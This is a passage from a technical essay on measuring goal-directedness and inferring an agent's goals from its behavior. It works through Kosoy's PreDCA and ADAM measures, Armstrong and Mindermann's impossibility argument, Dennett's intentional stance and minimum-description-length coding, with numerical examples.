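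Even so, Beatty and Crawford (2011) warn in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* that a pass could be a triumph for economic theory or a sign that the test is so weak that almost anything passes. For example, if no two of the shopper's budgets cross, no purchases can violate GARP, and passing is as uninformative as maximizing a constant utility function.

In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed comparing real shoppers with imaginary ones who choose at random. His power index is the probability that someone who picks a random point on each budget line will violate GARP. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) calculates it for two experiments. In the first, subjects divided money between themselves and a partner, and 9% violated GARP, compared with 75% of random choosers. In the second, subjects traded off the size of a prize against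 the chance of winning it, and 44% violated GARP, compared with 91% of random choosers.

We can convert these figures into bits. A random chooser passes the first test 25% of the time, so passing it counts as 2 bits. Only 9% of random choosers pass the second, so passing it counts as about 3.5 bits.

Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, which Beatty and Crawford apply to household purchases, instead takes the share of people who fit a theory and subtracts the share of all possible choices that would fit it. For the two experiments this gives 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 and 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47. So the theory does better in the first experiment, even though the second test is harder for an individual to pass. Selten's measure suits the economists' purpose of judging a theory across many people, but B is closer to what we need for judging a single policy against a single goal.

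Andreoni and colleagues find Bronars's random shopper natural and simple but object that it ignores what people tend to choose. Two budgets might cross at a point that random shoppers often choose and real people rarely do. The test would then look powerful but rarely detect inconsistency in real people. B has the same weakness, since it also depends on the choice of random policies.

### A policy that makes 1,000 choices

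The lever machine is too small to show how B changes over longer stretches of behavior. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices between 0 and 1 without observing anything, so its behavior is a list of 1,000 digits. The baseline picks each digit by a fair coin flip, so every list has probability 2^(−1000). The candidate goal is to match a simple pattern, such as alternating 0s and 1s, and its utility is the number of places where the list matches the pattern. Suppose this goal takes 20 bits to describe. The agent's policy matches the pattern in 900 places, and its 100 misses are scattered irregularly.

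To find B, we count the lists that match in at least 900 places and divide by the number of all lists:

B = −log₂ [ Σ_{k=900}^{1000} C(1000, k) / 2^1000 ] ≈ 535 bits

C(1000, k) is the number of lists with exactly k matches. The sum is about 2^465, a tiny fraction of the 2^1000 possible lists.

A simpler formula gives most of the 535 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits per flip, 0.531 bits less than a fair coin. Over 1,000 choices the difference adds up to 531 bits, and the exact count adds the last four. For a given accuracy, B therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of choices. An agent that matches 90 choices out of 100 is as accurate as one that matches 900 out of 1,000, but scores only about 56 bits.

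One of Yudkowsky's commenters complained that optimization power seemed to depend more on the size of the problem than on anything else. For inferring goals, this is reasonable, since 1,000 choices contain much more evidence than 100. But we can't use B to measure skill without knowing how long the task was.

B also rises unevenly with the number of matches.

| Matches out of 1,000 | B in bits |
|---|---|
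| 500 | 1 |
| 600 | 33 |
| 750 | 193 |
| 900 | 535 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |

Random lists nearly always match in 450 to 550 places, and a policy with 600 matches beats all but about one random list in seven billion. The last 100 matches add almost as many bits as the first 900.

### Units, environments and ranks

Utilities have no natural unit or zero point, so a measure of goal-directedness should not depend on either. B meets this requirement, because multiplying every utility by a positive number or adding a constant never changes which policies do at least as well as π. Ng and Russell's remedy depends on the unit, because it measures the observed policy's lead over other policies in reward. It therefore has to cap the size of rewards, or the lead could grow without limit.

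Multiplying the utility function by a negative number does change B, as it should. If the goal is to avoid the pattern, a list with 900 matches does worse than nearly every random list, so its B is close to 0. Because B is higher when a policy does better on the goal, it can distinguish a goal from its negation, which a simplicity prior could not reliably do.

The score depends on the environment prior ζ because B compares expected utilities. "Always A" scored 2 bits for coin collecting when the A-world had a probability of 3/4. With the same policy and goal, the score falls to 0.4 bits if the two worlds are equally likely, because six of every eight random policies then do at least as well, and to 0.2 bits if the A-world has a probability of 1/4. A dogmatic prior under which coins stop after any pull of A could even give "always B" the full 3 bits for collecting coins. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*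 (2021), which sets out a theory of agents that Kosoy helped develop, therefore defines an agent's intelligence only relative to a baseline mixture of policies, a prior and a loss function (a utility function with its sign reversed).

B depends only on how π ranks among random policies. This makes it independent of units, but it also means B doesn't measure how much better or worse those policies are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that gets the second best of three outcomes. If the outcomes are equally likely by default, the agent scores about 0.6 bits whether their utilities are 100, 99 and 0 or 100, 1 and 0, even though it did much better in the first case.

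None of the repairs the post considers works well. One is to find the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the agent's. That share changes when we add a constant to every utility. Measuring utilities from the worst outcome fixes this, but then adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening changes the score. Another proposal, by John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities so that each extra unit of utility counts as an extra bit. Measuring utility in cents instead of dollars then multiplies the bits by 100.

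The loss is tolerable for inferring goals. In the 1,000-choice example, a goal under which the last match is worth a million and each earlier one a penny gives every policy the same B as the plain count of matches. No method that uses only the ranking of policies can distinguish the two goals. But the same list is best under both, so a machine that confuses them does no harm here. The best choice would differ if the agent had to gamble, for instance between a sure 999 matches and an even chance of 1,000 or 0. In such settings B depends on the sizes of the utilities, because it ranks policies by expected utility.

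### Why the contrived goal still scores highest

B solves the problem of the constant goal, but it gives the contrived goal a very high score. For the agent with 900 matches, only one list in 2^1000 satisfies U_π, so B(π, U_π) is 1,000 bits, against 535 for the simple pattern. For every policy π, U_π has the maximum possible B, −log₂ ξ(π), so if we rank goals by B alone, no goal can score higher than the contrived one.

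*PreDCA* gives the example of a table that is "really good at being the exact table it is now". Yudkowsky raises the same worry about 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string. He asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly that string. If one did, it achieved 30 bits of optimization.

His answer is that we should ascribe a goal only if stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is saves more bits in the rest of the description of what happens than the statement itself takes. In the coin's case, stating the wish takes about 30 bits, as many as stating the string, so supposing that there is a mind doesn't shorten the description.

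The same reasoning suggests subtracting the length of each goal's description from its score. The pattern takes 20 bits to describe, whereas a description of U_π has to include where each of the 100 misses falls. U_π leads by 465 bits before the subtraction, so the pattern scores higher only if U_π's description is more than 465 bits longer than the pattern's.

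## Kosoy's proposal to combine simplicity with beating random

There are about 2^464 ways to place 100 misses among 1,000 choices, so a description of U_π needs about 464 bits to record where the agent's misses fall. If the pattern takes another 20 bits, and the number of misses and the instruction to reward this exact list take 20 more, the total is about 504 bits. A goal's net score, S(π, U), is B(π, U) minus K(U). With the fair-coin baseline, some candidate goals for this agent compare as follows.

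| Candidate goal | B in bits | K(U) in bits | Net score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the pattern | 535 | 20 | 515 |
| Produce exactly this list | 1,000 | 504 | 496 |
| Nothing (constant utility) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Break the pattern as often as possible | 0 | 25 | −25 |

The simple pattern scores higher, but only by 19 bits. The contrived goal also scores high because coin flips rarely produce a regular list, so any list with a short description gets a high score for the goal of being that list. A list of 1,000 zeros would score over 980.

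Kosoy has proposed three versions of the net score. In the first and third, the difficulty of a goal depends on how long a program must be, or how many resources it must use, to do as well as the agent. The second doesn't specify a baseline, but she recommends one that favors simple policies. She intends all three to give the contrived goal a score of about zero.

### Goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy first asked whether an observer who knows only a policy can tell whether it is goal-directed, and toward what. The observer can't test this by checking whether the policy takes far more bits to describe than a goal U, because "do whatever maximizes U under the prior ζ" already describes the best policy. If a computer can calculate ζ, this description is only a fixed number of bits longer than K(U) + K(ζ), so the best policy can never be much more complex than the goal and the prior together.

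Suppose a safe takes a code of 10,000 binary digits. A fixed program scrambles the digits, and the safe opens if the result begins with 2,000 zeros. About one code in 2^2000 works, and the scrambling is thorough enough that the only way to find one is to try codes one by one. An agent types an irregular code, and the safe opens. Suppose the goal "open the safe" takes 500 bits to state, mostly for the scrambling program. The policy "try every code in your head and type the first that works" might take 520 bits. Judged by description length alone, this policy is only slightly more complex than the goal, even though the search would outlast the universe.

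Kosoy's first solution was to charge for computation as well. Her resource-bounded complexity C(x) adds up five costs, each with its own price:

- the length of a program that builds the working system, such as a policy or a utility function;
- the time that program takes to run;
- the memory that program needs;
- the time the finished system takes to run;
- the memory the finished system needs.

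For a trained AI system, the building program's time and memory are those used in training. The proposal uses the logarithm of each time, so searching through 2^n possibilities counts about as much as storing n bits.

Under C, opening the safe takes about 2,000 bits, whether the policy stores a working code or searches for one. The first working code in numerical order has about 2,000 digits after its leading zeros. A search would go through about 2^2000 codes, and the logarithm of that number is 2,000. Checking a single code is quick, so suppose C(U) is still about 500.

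Kosoy's definition gives a policy π a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some utility function U and some prior ζ satisfy the following condition for every policy π′:

if E_ζ(U | π′) ≥ E_ζ(U | π), then C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

The first half selects the rivals that do at least as well as π on U. The second half requires each of them to take at least g more bits to describe than the goal and the prior together. The default prior ζ₀ weights each environment by 2^(−C), and the relative entropy D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures in bits how far ζ is from ζ₀.

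In the safe example, ζ is the default prior, so D is 0. Every policy that opens the safe takes at least about 2,000 bits to describe and the goal takes 500, so g is about 1,500. Under the contrived goal U_π, the only policies that do as well as the agent are those that type its exact code, which take about 10,000 bits because the code is irregular. U_π contains the same code, so it also takes about 10,000 bits, and g is about 0.

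Kosoy notes that for a fixed goal and prior, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and each policy weighted by 2^(−C). It is therefore close to B with a baseline that makes policies less likely as C increases.

The term D is meant to stop anyone from hiding the policy in the agent's beliefs, as in the dogmatic prior. Kosoy says that hiding it there gains nothing, because ζ would then add as much complexity as the policy. That is true if D measures the information ζ adds to the default prior, ζ₀. But with the two priors in the order she writes them, D measures the extent to which ζ gives too little weight to possibilities included in ζ₀. For example, a prior could put all but a millionth of its weight on a world where any departure from π ends the supply of coins, and distribute the last millionth as ζ₀ does. D would then be at most 20 bits, however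 complicated π is. Under this prior, 1,000 arbitrary choices would look like highly skilled coin collecting. Swapping the two priors inside D would repair the definition, and Kosoy's later measure accounts for beliefs in a different way.

### The exchange about contrived rewards

A reader of the proposal objected that describing a policy as reward maximization compresses every policy equally well. Adding a short piece of code to any policy gives a contrived reward function that the policy maximizes, and this function takes only a few bits more to describe than the policy itself. A complexity test should therefore not be able to separate goal-directed policies from the rest.

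Kosoy replied that even the few extra bits are far too many. In her sense, a policy is intelligent only if it takes many more bits to describe than the goal that explains it. The wrapped reward takes about as many bits to describe as the policy, so it doesn't make the policy count as intelligent.

The reader then pointed out that the wrapper also works in reverse. Given the reward function, a short program can recover the policy by checking which action the function rewards. Any trick that shortens the reward's description therefore shortens the policy's too, and the policy's description can never be much longer than the reward's. Kosoy agreed that this holds for the contrived reward but denied that it holds for others. Her measure rejects the contrived reward because other rewards can do better, and it rates a policy as unintelligent if the contrived reward is the best available.

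The safe example shows why she is right. Recovering a policy from U_π takes one quick check per action, but recovering one from "open the safe" takes a search through 2^2000 codes, for which C adds 2,000 bits. The reader's inequality holds only when it is easy to work out which actions maximize the reward.

If computing is not penalized, however, the search adds no penalty and the reader's inequality holds for every goal, as long as the prior is computable. Kosoy first concluded that her idea needed a penalty for computing. She later corrected this, because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, even though it is a mixture of computable environments. "Maximize U under the Solomonoff prior" is therefore not a program, and a policy that does it well can take many more bits to describe than the goal. So she also gave an unbounded version of goal-directed intelligence, with K in place of C and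 the Solomonoff prior as ζ₀.

If no program can match π's expected utility, g is infinite, and Kosoy calls the policy perfectly goal-directed. In the unbounded version, such a policy must be uncomputable. She also thinks that a policy that is perfectly goal-directed when computing takes few resources remains so when it takes many, which fits the intuition that an agent that is clever among fast computers is also clever among slow ones.

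### The weighting in PreDCA

Kosoy's second version turns the score into a probability for each goal. PreDCA is her proposal for an AI that works out who its user is and what the user wants, and then pursues it. As *PreDCA* summarizes it, the probability that an agent with policy π has the utility function U is

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr_{σ∼ξ}[ E_ζ(U | σ) ≥ E_ζ(U | π) ]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The numerator is the simplicity prior over goals. The denominator is the chance that a random policy σ does at least as well as π, so the weight doubles each time that chance halves. Taking logarithms gives the net score, B(π, U) − K(U). A lead of 19 bits makes the simple pattern about 520,000 times as probable as the contrived goal. The weights of all goals add up to at most 1/ξ(π), so they can be rescaled into probabilities whenever the baseline gives π a positive chance.

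The formula resembles Bayes's theorem, but it multiplies the prior by 1/Pr where the theorem would use the probability that an agent with goal U behaves like π. Since B does not model how such agents behave, the resulting numbers are best read as a ranking of goals.

The result depends on ξ, and *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* recommends a simplicity prior for both ξ and ζ. Under such a baseline, the chance of drawing π is about 2^(−K(π)), so the contrived goal has a B of about K(π). Describing that goal also takes about K(π) bits, because a short program can read π off U_π. Its net score is therefore about 0 for every policy, including the list of 1,000 zeros. The simple pattern "alternate 0 and 1" also loses its 515 bits, because it is one of the most likely policies under a simplicity prior. Beating random by matching it is then worth at most about 20 bits, roughly the length of the goal's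 description.

PreDCA also uses the net score to decide which program the user is. Many programs fit the user's recorded actions and differ only in what they would do in situations that never came up. PreDCA picks the one with the highest net score, which assumes that the user would have acted as purposefully in those situations as the recorded actions allow.

### ADAM

In 2023 Kosoy proposed the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, as a measure of how much of an agent a policy is:

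g(π) = sup_{U,M} [ min_{π′} K(π′) − K(U, M) ], where π′ ranges over the policies with E_{ζ_M}(U | π′) ≥ E_{ζ_M}(U | π)

U can be any computable utility function with values between 0 and 1, and M can be any universal machine. ζ_M is the Solomonoff prior built on M, so the choice of M sets the agent's beliefs. For each pair of U and M, the minimum selects the shortest program that does at least as well as π. K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to describe U and M together on a fixed reference machine. The supremum ("sup") is the best result over all pairs, or the limit the results approach if there is no best one.

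The minimum is high only if π does well at something that short programs do badly. The subtraction ensures that the difficulty doesn't come from the goal or the beliefs. A machine whose prior penalizes every departure from π has to contain π, so its description takes about K(π) bits, and subtracting them cancels whatever the machine gains. This closes the gap that D left in the first version.

Two variants replace the shortest rival with a probability:

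g′(π) = sup_{U,M} [ −log₂ Pr_{π′∼ξ}[ E_{ζ_M}(U | π′) ≥ E_{ζ_M}(U | π) ] − K(U, M) ]

g″(π) = log₂ E_{(U,M)∼ψ}[ 1 / Pr_{π′∼ξ}[ E_{ζ_M}(U | π′) ≥ E_{ζ_M}(U | π) ] ]

Here ξ is a Solomonoff prior over policies, ψ is one over pairs of a goal and a machine, and the outer E in g″ is an average over ψ. The variant g′ is the net score of the best pair, after subtracting the complexity of the beliefs as well as the goal. It can be lower than g because many long rivals can have more combined weight than one short one. For example, if the shortest rival takes 100 bits but 2^30 others take 110 bits each, the others have a combined weight of 2^(−80), which lowers the first term from 100 bits to about 80.

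The variant g″ averages over all pairs instead of taking the best, so it is at least about as large as g′. If PreDCA's weights cover beliefs as well as goals, g″ is also the logarithm of their sum. Kosoy leaves open whether g, g′ and g″ agree up to a constant. If g′ and g″ do, then for every policy, the most probable explanation under PreDCA has at least some fixed share of the total probability, however many slightly worse explanations there are.

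For inferring goals, Kosoy starts with the case in which the prior is known:

g₀(π) = sup_U [ min_{π′} K(π′) − K(U) ], where π′ ranges over the policies with E_ζ(U | π′) ≥ E_ζ(U | π)

The candidate goals for π are the utility functions that reach or nearly reach this supremum. The contrived function U_π should normally not be among them. Only π itself does as well as π on U_π, and U_π has about the same complexity as π, K(π), so the bracket comes to about 0 or less. This excludes U_π only when some other goal scores well above 0. If g₀(π) is near 0, the contrived function ties with the best explanation, and it is sensible to conclude that the policy has no goal worth attributing to it.

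Kosoy fixes the prior first because behavior cannot fully separate beliefs from wants. On the lever machine, one player might give the A-world a probability of 3/4 and value every coin at 1. Another might give both worlds a probability of 1/2 and value a coin at 1.5 in the A-world and 0.5 in the B-world. Both players rank all policies the same way, because only the product of probability and value affects the choice. Kosoy suggests inferring this product when neither the probability nor the value is known.

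### Stated properties and open problems

Kosoy lists four properties of ADAM that she considers easy to check:

- AIXI scores infinity, because no program matches it under its own prior.
- A computable policy scores at most about K(π), because π is always one of its own rivals. The score therefore indicates how many of the bits needed to describe π contribute to its agency. The same reading applies to the code typed into the safe, where 1,500 of the 10,000 bits counted toward opening it.
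- Computable policies can score as high as we like, and for some of them nearly the whole description counts. Kosoy can show this second part for g but not for g′ or g″, which is why she slightly prefers g.
- Changing the reference machine changes the score by at most a constant.

The last property is an advantage over Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's standard intelligence measure, on which AIXI can score near the minimum after a change of machine. ADAM allows any machine as a possible source of the agent's beliefs, so the reference machine is used only to count bits. The constant can still be large, as it can for K itself. The measure g₀ is less robust, because its result is stable if we change only the machine used to count bits but still depends on the initial prior ζ.

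Infinite scores also show how idealized ADAM is. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* treats agents as programs running inside the world they reason about. No agent can score infinity in that framework, though Kosoy expects some to have arbitrarily high finite scores. She regards ADAM as a toy model that will eventually need a complexity measure that penalizes computation, partly because the program for an explicit optimizer can be very short.

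The rest is conjecture or open question. Kosoy conjectures that chance rarely produces agency. If a program uses coin flips to generate a policy, the average score of the policies it generates should not exceed the length of the program by more than a constant. Coin flips easily produce policies with long descriptions, such as a random table of actions, so the conjecture means that almost none of the bits in those descriptions contribute to agency.

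She also asks how densely the scores are spaced, meaning how narrow an interval above any given number is sure to contain some policy's score. A policy that a machine with n internal states can carry out takes at most on the order of n log n bits to describe, which caps its score. Nobody knows whether the scores of such policies come near the cap. For the earlier measure, Kosoy asked how hard it is to calculate a policy's score or to produce a policy with a given score, and she had no answer.

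Kosoy argues, against Armstrong, that agents with high enough scores have well-defined goals. She needs a uniqueness result to show this, but the versions she first stated were false, though others may hold. For now, her claim rests on the definitions and on how they correctly treat the contrived goal.

### What happens to the impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems remain true under Kosoy's proposal, but they concern planner-reward pairs, which must reproduce every action. Kosoy scores the goal alone, and the goal does not have to reproduce the policy. Its score rises by one bit for each halving of the share of random policies that achieve the goal at least as well as the observed policy.

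Kosoy therefore never has to describe the planner, which was the part that needed a long description. Errors such as anchoring lower the person's score on the goal but do not lengthen the explanation. Her method could still find the intended goal even if Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that reasonable accounts are more complex than degenerate ones is true.

With their figure of 1,000,000 bits for the policy, two of the three degenerate explanations, the zero reward and the reward for following π, now score about 0, and the third, the negation of the reward for following π, scores about −1,000,000. A sensible goal would beat all three if, say, it took 100,000 bits to specify and every program that served it as well as the person does took at least 300,000. These two numbers are invented, and nobody has calculated the real ones for a human being. Kosoy's proposal works on people only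 if the second is well above the first.

The negated goal fares much worse than it did under the simplicity prior, which separated it from the ordinary goal by only a few bits. With the fair-coin baseline, the agent with 900 matches gets 535 bits more for matching the pattern than for breaking it. No ordinary programming language could offset that gap by making the negated goal shorter to write. The gap shrinks as behavior approaches chance. An agent that matches the pattern in 500 of 1,000 places gets about 1 bit for either matching or breaking it.

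Another commenter objected that Kosoy's program would not refute the impossibility result even if her conjecture about well-defined goals were true, because two different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that the aim is a machine that serves the unknown goal, not recovery of the exact utility function, and that two utility functions with the same optimal policy are interchangeable for this purpose.

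Kosoy sees a problem with her own answer. A policy's goal can probably be inferred exactly only as its score goes to infinity, and a policy with an infinite score is already optimal, so a machine could not improve on it. At any finite score, the inferred goal will be somewhat wrong, and the error may cancel the benefit of pursuing it more competently. She suggests giving the machine an advantage the person lacks, such as faster hardware that runs calculations the person never could.

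### Is beating random a normative assumption?

The requirement to beat random is a normative assumption by Armstrong and Mindermann's definition. It favors the hypothesis that a person wants food and plans well over the hypothesis that they want to starve and plan backwards, and no observation could support that choice, because both hypotheses predict the same behavior. PreDCA's weighting also resembles the adjusted prior that Armstrong and Mindermann suggested, since it divides the simplicity prior by the chance that a random policy does as well. On this reading, Kosoy has supplied the kind of assumption they asked for. It is still disputed whether one assumption this general is enough.

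The other reading is that beating random is part of what it means to have a goal. If a stone always falls, nobody proposes that it wants to rise and keeps failing, because "want" would then explain nothing. Attributing the negated goal would misuse the word, so a rule that excludes it would make no further claim about the facts.

Kosoy also argues that questions such as whether an AI is safe, or which AI we should build, only make sense if we already regard ourselves as agents who choose according to fairly well-defined values. Anyone who asks them has therefore accepted this view before using any method of inference. She compares these values to the sun's center of mass. It is not perfectly well defined, because it is unclear which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers can still sensibly discuss it. She adds that people who learn about one of their own biases often change their behavior,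 which suggests that the bias was never part of what they wanted.

The second reading explains why the assumption seems innocent. But even if we define "goal" so that nobody is ever systematically bad at pursuing their own, we still have to ask whether a machine should serve people's goals in that sense.

Suppose someone longs for friends but is so anxious that they decline every invitation. A person who answered invitations by flipping a coin would make more friends, so "make friends" scores almost no bits over random. "Be left alone" scores many and is just as short. A machine that followed the score would therefore help this person avoid company. Most people who knew them would call that a mistake, based on something other than the person's success, perhaps what they say about being lonely.

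In Kosoy's fuller theory, an agent's policy includes the calculations it runs in its head as well as its outward behavior, so she argues that the policy partly reflects conscious thought. The anxious person may spend every evening rehearsing conversations, which a random policy would hardly ever do, and which makes sense for someone who wants company. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to this larger policy. The rehearsals are compatible with a wish for solitude and a mind that works against that wish, so they are evidence that the person wants company only if we assume that people's thoughts, like their actions, tend to serve what they want.

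## Ascribing a goal as a way of compressing a policy

Another reason to ascribe goals is that they can make behavior easier to describe. At first, this reason seems not to depend on any assumption about people serving their own wants. On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that stating the goal shortens the description of what the system does. Kosoy once suggested requiring utility functions and priors to have short descriptions, since taking the "intentional stance" toward a system is "only useful if it results in compression".

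### The intentional stance

The term comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out what the system is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that any system whose behavior we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs.

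Dennett's recipe starts by assuming perfect rationality and a standard list of desires, such as survival, food and comfort, and lowers the assumed rationality where necessary. Attributing a bizarre or harmful desire requires a special explanation. This rules out interpreting someone who eats regularly as wanting to starve and failing at every meal, but only because the recipe starts with the desires a person ought to have. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that a normative assumption.

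Dennett thinks the stance is unjustified for some things, such as his lectern, because ascribing goals to the lectern would add nothing to the predictions we can already make. The blog post *The Intentional Stance* (2014) objects that if having beliefs depends only on how successfully an observer can apply the stance, it is unclear how there can also be objective limits on where it applies. Dennett's later work suggests such a limit, which we can measure in bits.

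### Patterns and exceptions

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) uses pictures made of 900 black and white dots, arranged in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the rows together form five black bars. Dennett then adds random noise, a little to some pictures and a lot to others.

Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots depart from the bars, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if nobody ever finds it. In the noisiest picture the bars have disappeared, and the rule with its exceptions tends to take slightly more than 900 bits.

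The exceptions need efficient coding. Suppose a quarter of the dots, 225 of them, break the rule. Naming each one separately takes about 10 bits, or over 2,200 bits in all, far more than sending the whole picture. But if we number every possible set of 225 exceptions, we can send only the number of the right set, which takes about 725 bits. That is shorter than sending the whole picture, so even this noisy picture contains a real pattern.

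One might cheat by giving each picture a name, such as "F", and sending only the name. Dennett answers that the names must belong to a system that can describe any picture. There are 2^900 possible pictures, so in the worst case a name takes 900 bits. Calling a goal "the thing this agent does" would have the same problem, because the receiver would still have to learn what the agent does.

Dennett also uses "compression" for a saving in effort. He imagines a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. To predict its next move, we could calculate the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, or we could work out the best chess move. The second method takes far less calculation, even though the Game of Life's rule is very short. A measure based on K alone does not count this saving, because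 K measures only the length of a description in bits.

### Minimum description length

Statisticians had already made the trade-off between rules and exceptions into a general method. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) traces it to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, though Wallace and Boulton had proposed a version in 1968, as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out. The principle is to choose the model M that minimizes

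L(M) + L(x | M), where L(x | M) = −log₂ P(x | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(x | M) is the number needed to describe the data x to someone who already knows the model. Together they give the length of a two-part code. L(x | M) is a logarithm because an efficient code gives likely data short code words. Data with probability 1/8 under the model takes 3 bits. The total is longer than necessary if the model is so simple that it leaves too much for the second part, or if it takes too many bits itself because it fits every accident of the data.

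Kolmogorov proposed a version of the two-part code in which the model is a finite set S containing the data x. The code first describes S and then gives the position of x within it, which takes log₂|S| bits. One extreme choice of S is the set of all strings, which is short to describe but explains nothing about x. The other is the set containing only x, which takes as many bits to describe as x itself. These correspond to the constant utility function and the contrived one, respectively. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) argues that two-part codes need a limited class of models, as in Rissanen's method.

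### A goal as the first part of a code

Yudkowsky's message-length criterion is an informal account of how goals fit into this scheme, and a little algebra makes it exact. Suppose a sender wants to describe a policy π to a receiver who knows the environment prior ζ and the baseline ξ and can do any computation needed. The sender can describe π as follows.

1. State a goal U, which takes K(U) bits.
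2. State the level of performance that π reaches on U.
3. Say which policy π is among those that reach at least this level.

Without a goal, the receiver would need −log₂ ξ(π) bits to single out π. The policies that do at least as well as π on U have a total probability of 2^(−B) under ξ, by the definition of B. Once the receiver knows that π belongs to this group, its probability rises from ξ(π) to ξ(π)/2^(−B), so the last step takes −log₂ ξ(π) − B(π, U) bits. The total length is

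K(U) + (cost of the level) − log₂ ξ(π) − B(π, U) = −log₂ ξ(π) − S(π, U) + (cost of the level)

The term −log₂ ξ(π) is the same for every goal, so if we ignore the bits needed to specify the level, the goal with the highest net score gives the shortest description of the policy. Ascribing that goal shortens the description only if its net score exceeds the number of bits needed to specify the level.

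The sender can state the level in few bits by giving B rounded down to a whole number, and the receiver can work out which policies rank that high. If π takes a million bits under ξ, this number has at most about 20 binary digits, and the rounding wastes at most one bit. Including the level can therefore reverse the order of two goals only when their net scores are within about 21 bits of each other.

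For the agent whose 1,000 choices match a simple pattern in 900 places, stating the pattern takes 20 bits and stating the number of matches takes 10. There are about 2^465 lists with at least 900 matches, so singling out the agent's list takes 465 more. The total is 20 + 10 + 465 = 495 bits, against 1,000 for sending the list digit by digit. (The contrived goal gives a description almost as short, which reflects the choice of a fair coin as the baseline.)

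The saving depends heavily on how well the agent does.

| Matches | Goal | Level | Which list | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 10 | 999 | 1,029 |
| 600 | 20 | 10 | 967 | 997 |
| 750 | 20 | 10 | 807 | 837 |
| 900 | 20 | 10 | 465 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

An agent with 600 matches is almost certainly not choosing at random, but ascribing the goal to it saves only 3 bits. At 500 matches, ascribing the goal makes the description longer.

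*Orbits as Strong Models* (Banerjee, 2026) uses the same three-part structure for strings in general. A hypothesis sorts all strings into classes, and the description of a string gives the hypothesis, the string's class and its position within that class. The position counts as noise. A utility function likewise sorts policies by how well they do. For the agent with 900 matches, the noise is the 465 bits that the goal leaves unexplained.

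### The agent the code assumes

An efficient code corresponds to a probability model, and here the model is an agent that picks at random from all policies that reach a given level on its goal. AI safety researchers call a design much like this a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of options instead of taking the best one. In the two-part code, q is 2^(−B).

This helps to explain the unusual formula in PreDCA, which divides the simplicity prior by the chance that a random policy does as well. A quantilizer with goal U and q = 2^(−B) chooses π with probability ξ(π)/2^(−B). If we use Bayes's theorem and set q for each goal to the value that fits π best, the goal's probability is proportional to 2^(−K(U))/2^(−B), which is PreDCA's weight. The formula therefore amounts to modeling the agent as a quantilizer, which is a crude model of behavior. For the 1,000 choices, the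 crudeness matters little, because about 89% of the lists with at least 900 matches have exactly 900.

The normative assumption enters the model in the last step, which picks out the policy from those that do at least as well as π. The goal "break the pattern as often as possible" takes 25 bits, and almost every list does at least as well on it as the agent's, so the total is 25 + 10 + 1,000 = 1,035 bits. If the last step instead picked out the policy from those that do *at most* as well as π, the candidates would be the lists that break the pattern in at most 100 places, and so match it in at least 900. The total for the negated goal would then be 25 + 10 + 465 = 500 bits, only 5 more than for the intended goal.

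So compression alone does not exclude the negated goal. The code excludes it by describing agents only as succeeding at their goals to some degree, never as systematically failing at them.

### Rival goals for the same behavior

Dennett discusses two observers who bet on the next item in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer errors. Both make money. Dennett leaves the choice between the patterns to practical considerations, such as how dangerous errors are and how much calculation each observer can do.

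The two-part code measures both observers' advantages in bits, so they can be compared. Suppose another goal accounts for 60 of the agent's 100 misses, so that it matches the agent's list in 960 places. Identifying the list then takes 238 bits instead of 465, and this goal gives a shorter total description if it takes fewer than 247 bits to state. A 300-bit goal with the same fit would be more accurate than the first but would make the total description longer.

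The two goals tie at about 247 bits. Dennett thinks two interpretations of a person can also tie. He imagines Brown and Jones interpreting a woman named Ella. Their interpretations agree on most of what she believes and wants but sometimes predict different things, and in one case they disagree about whether she will kill herself. Each interpretation is right in some of these cases, but its successes may follow no pattern that would help either man improve his account. Dennett concludes that there could be two equally real patterns in her behavior and no deeper fact about which one describes her real beliefs.

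This conflicts with Kosoy's hope that agents with high enough scores have well-defined goals. The code does not settle the matter, because it ranks goals only as finely as the choice of programming language allows. Dennett's argument shows only that ties are possible. Kosoy has no uniqueness result, and one would have to show whether ties become rarer as agents become more capable.

### The telos margin

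*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* applies the compression view to agents. It starts from the saying that humans are "adaptation executors" rather than utility maximizers, meaning that they run a collection of evolved habits. Since a contrived utility function fits any such collection, the post looks for the difference between executors and maximizers in how efficiently a goal describes their behavior.

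The measure compares two descriptions of an agent:

- The behavior complexity is the length of the shortest program that turns the agent's history into its next action.
- The utility complexity is the length of the shortest description that uses a utility function for which the behavior is optimal. It includes the bits needed to pick out this behavior from all the others that are optimal for the same function.

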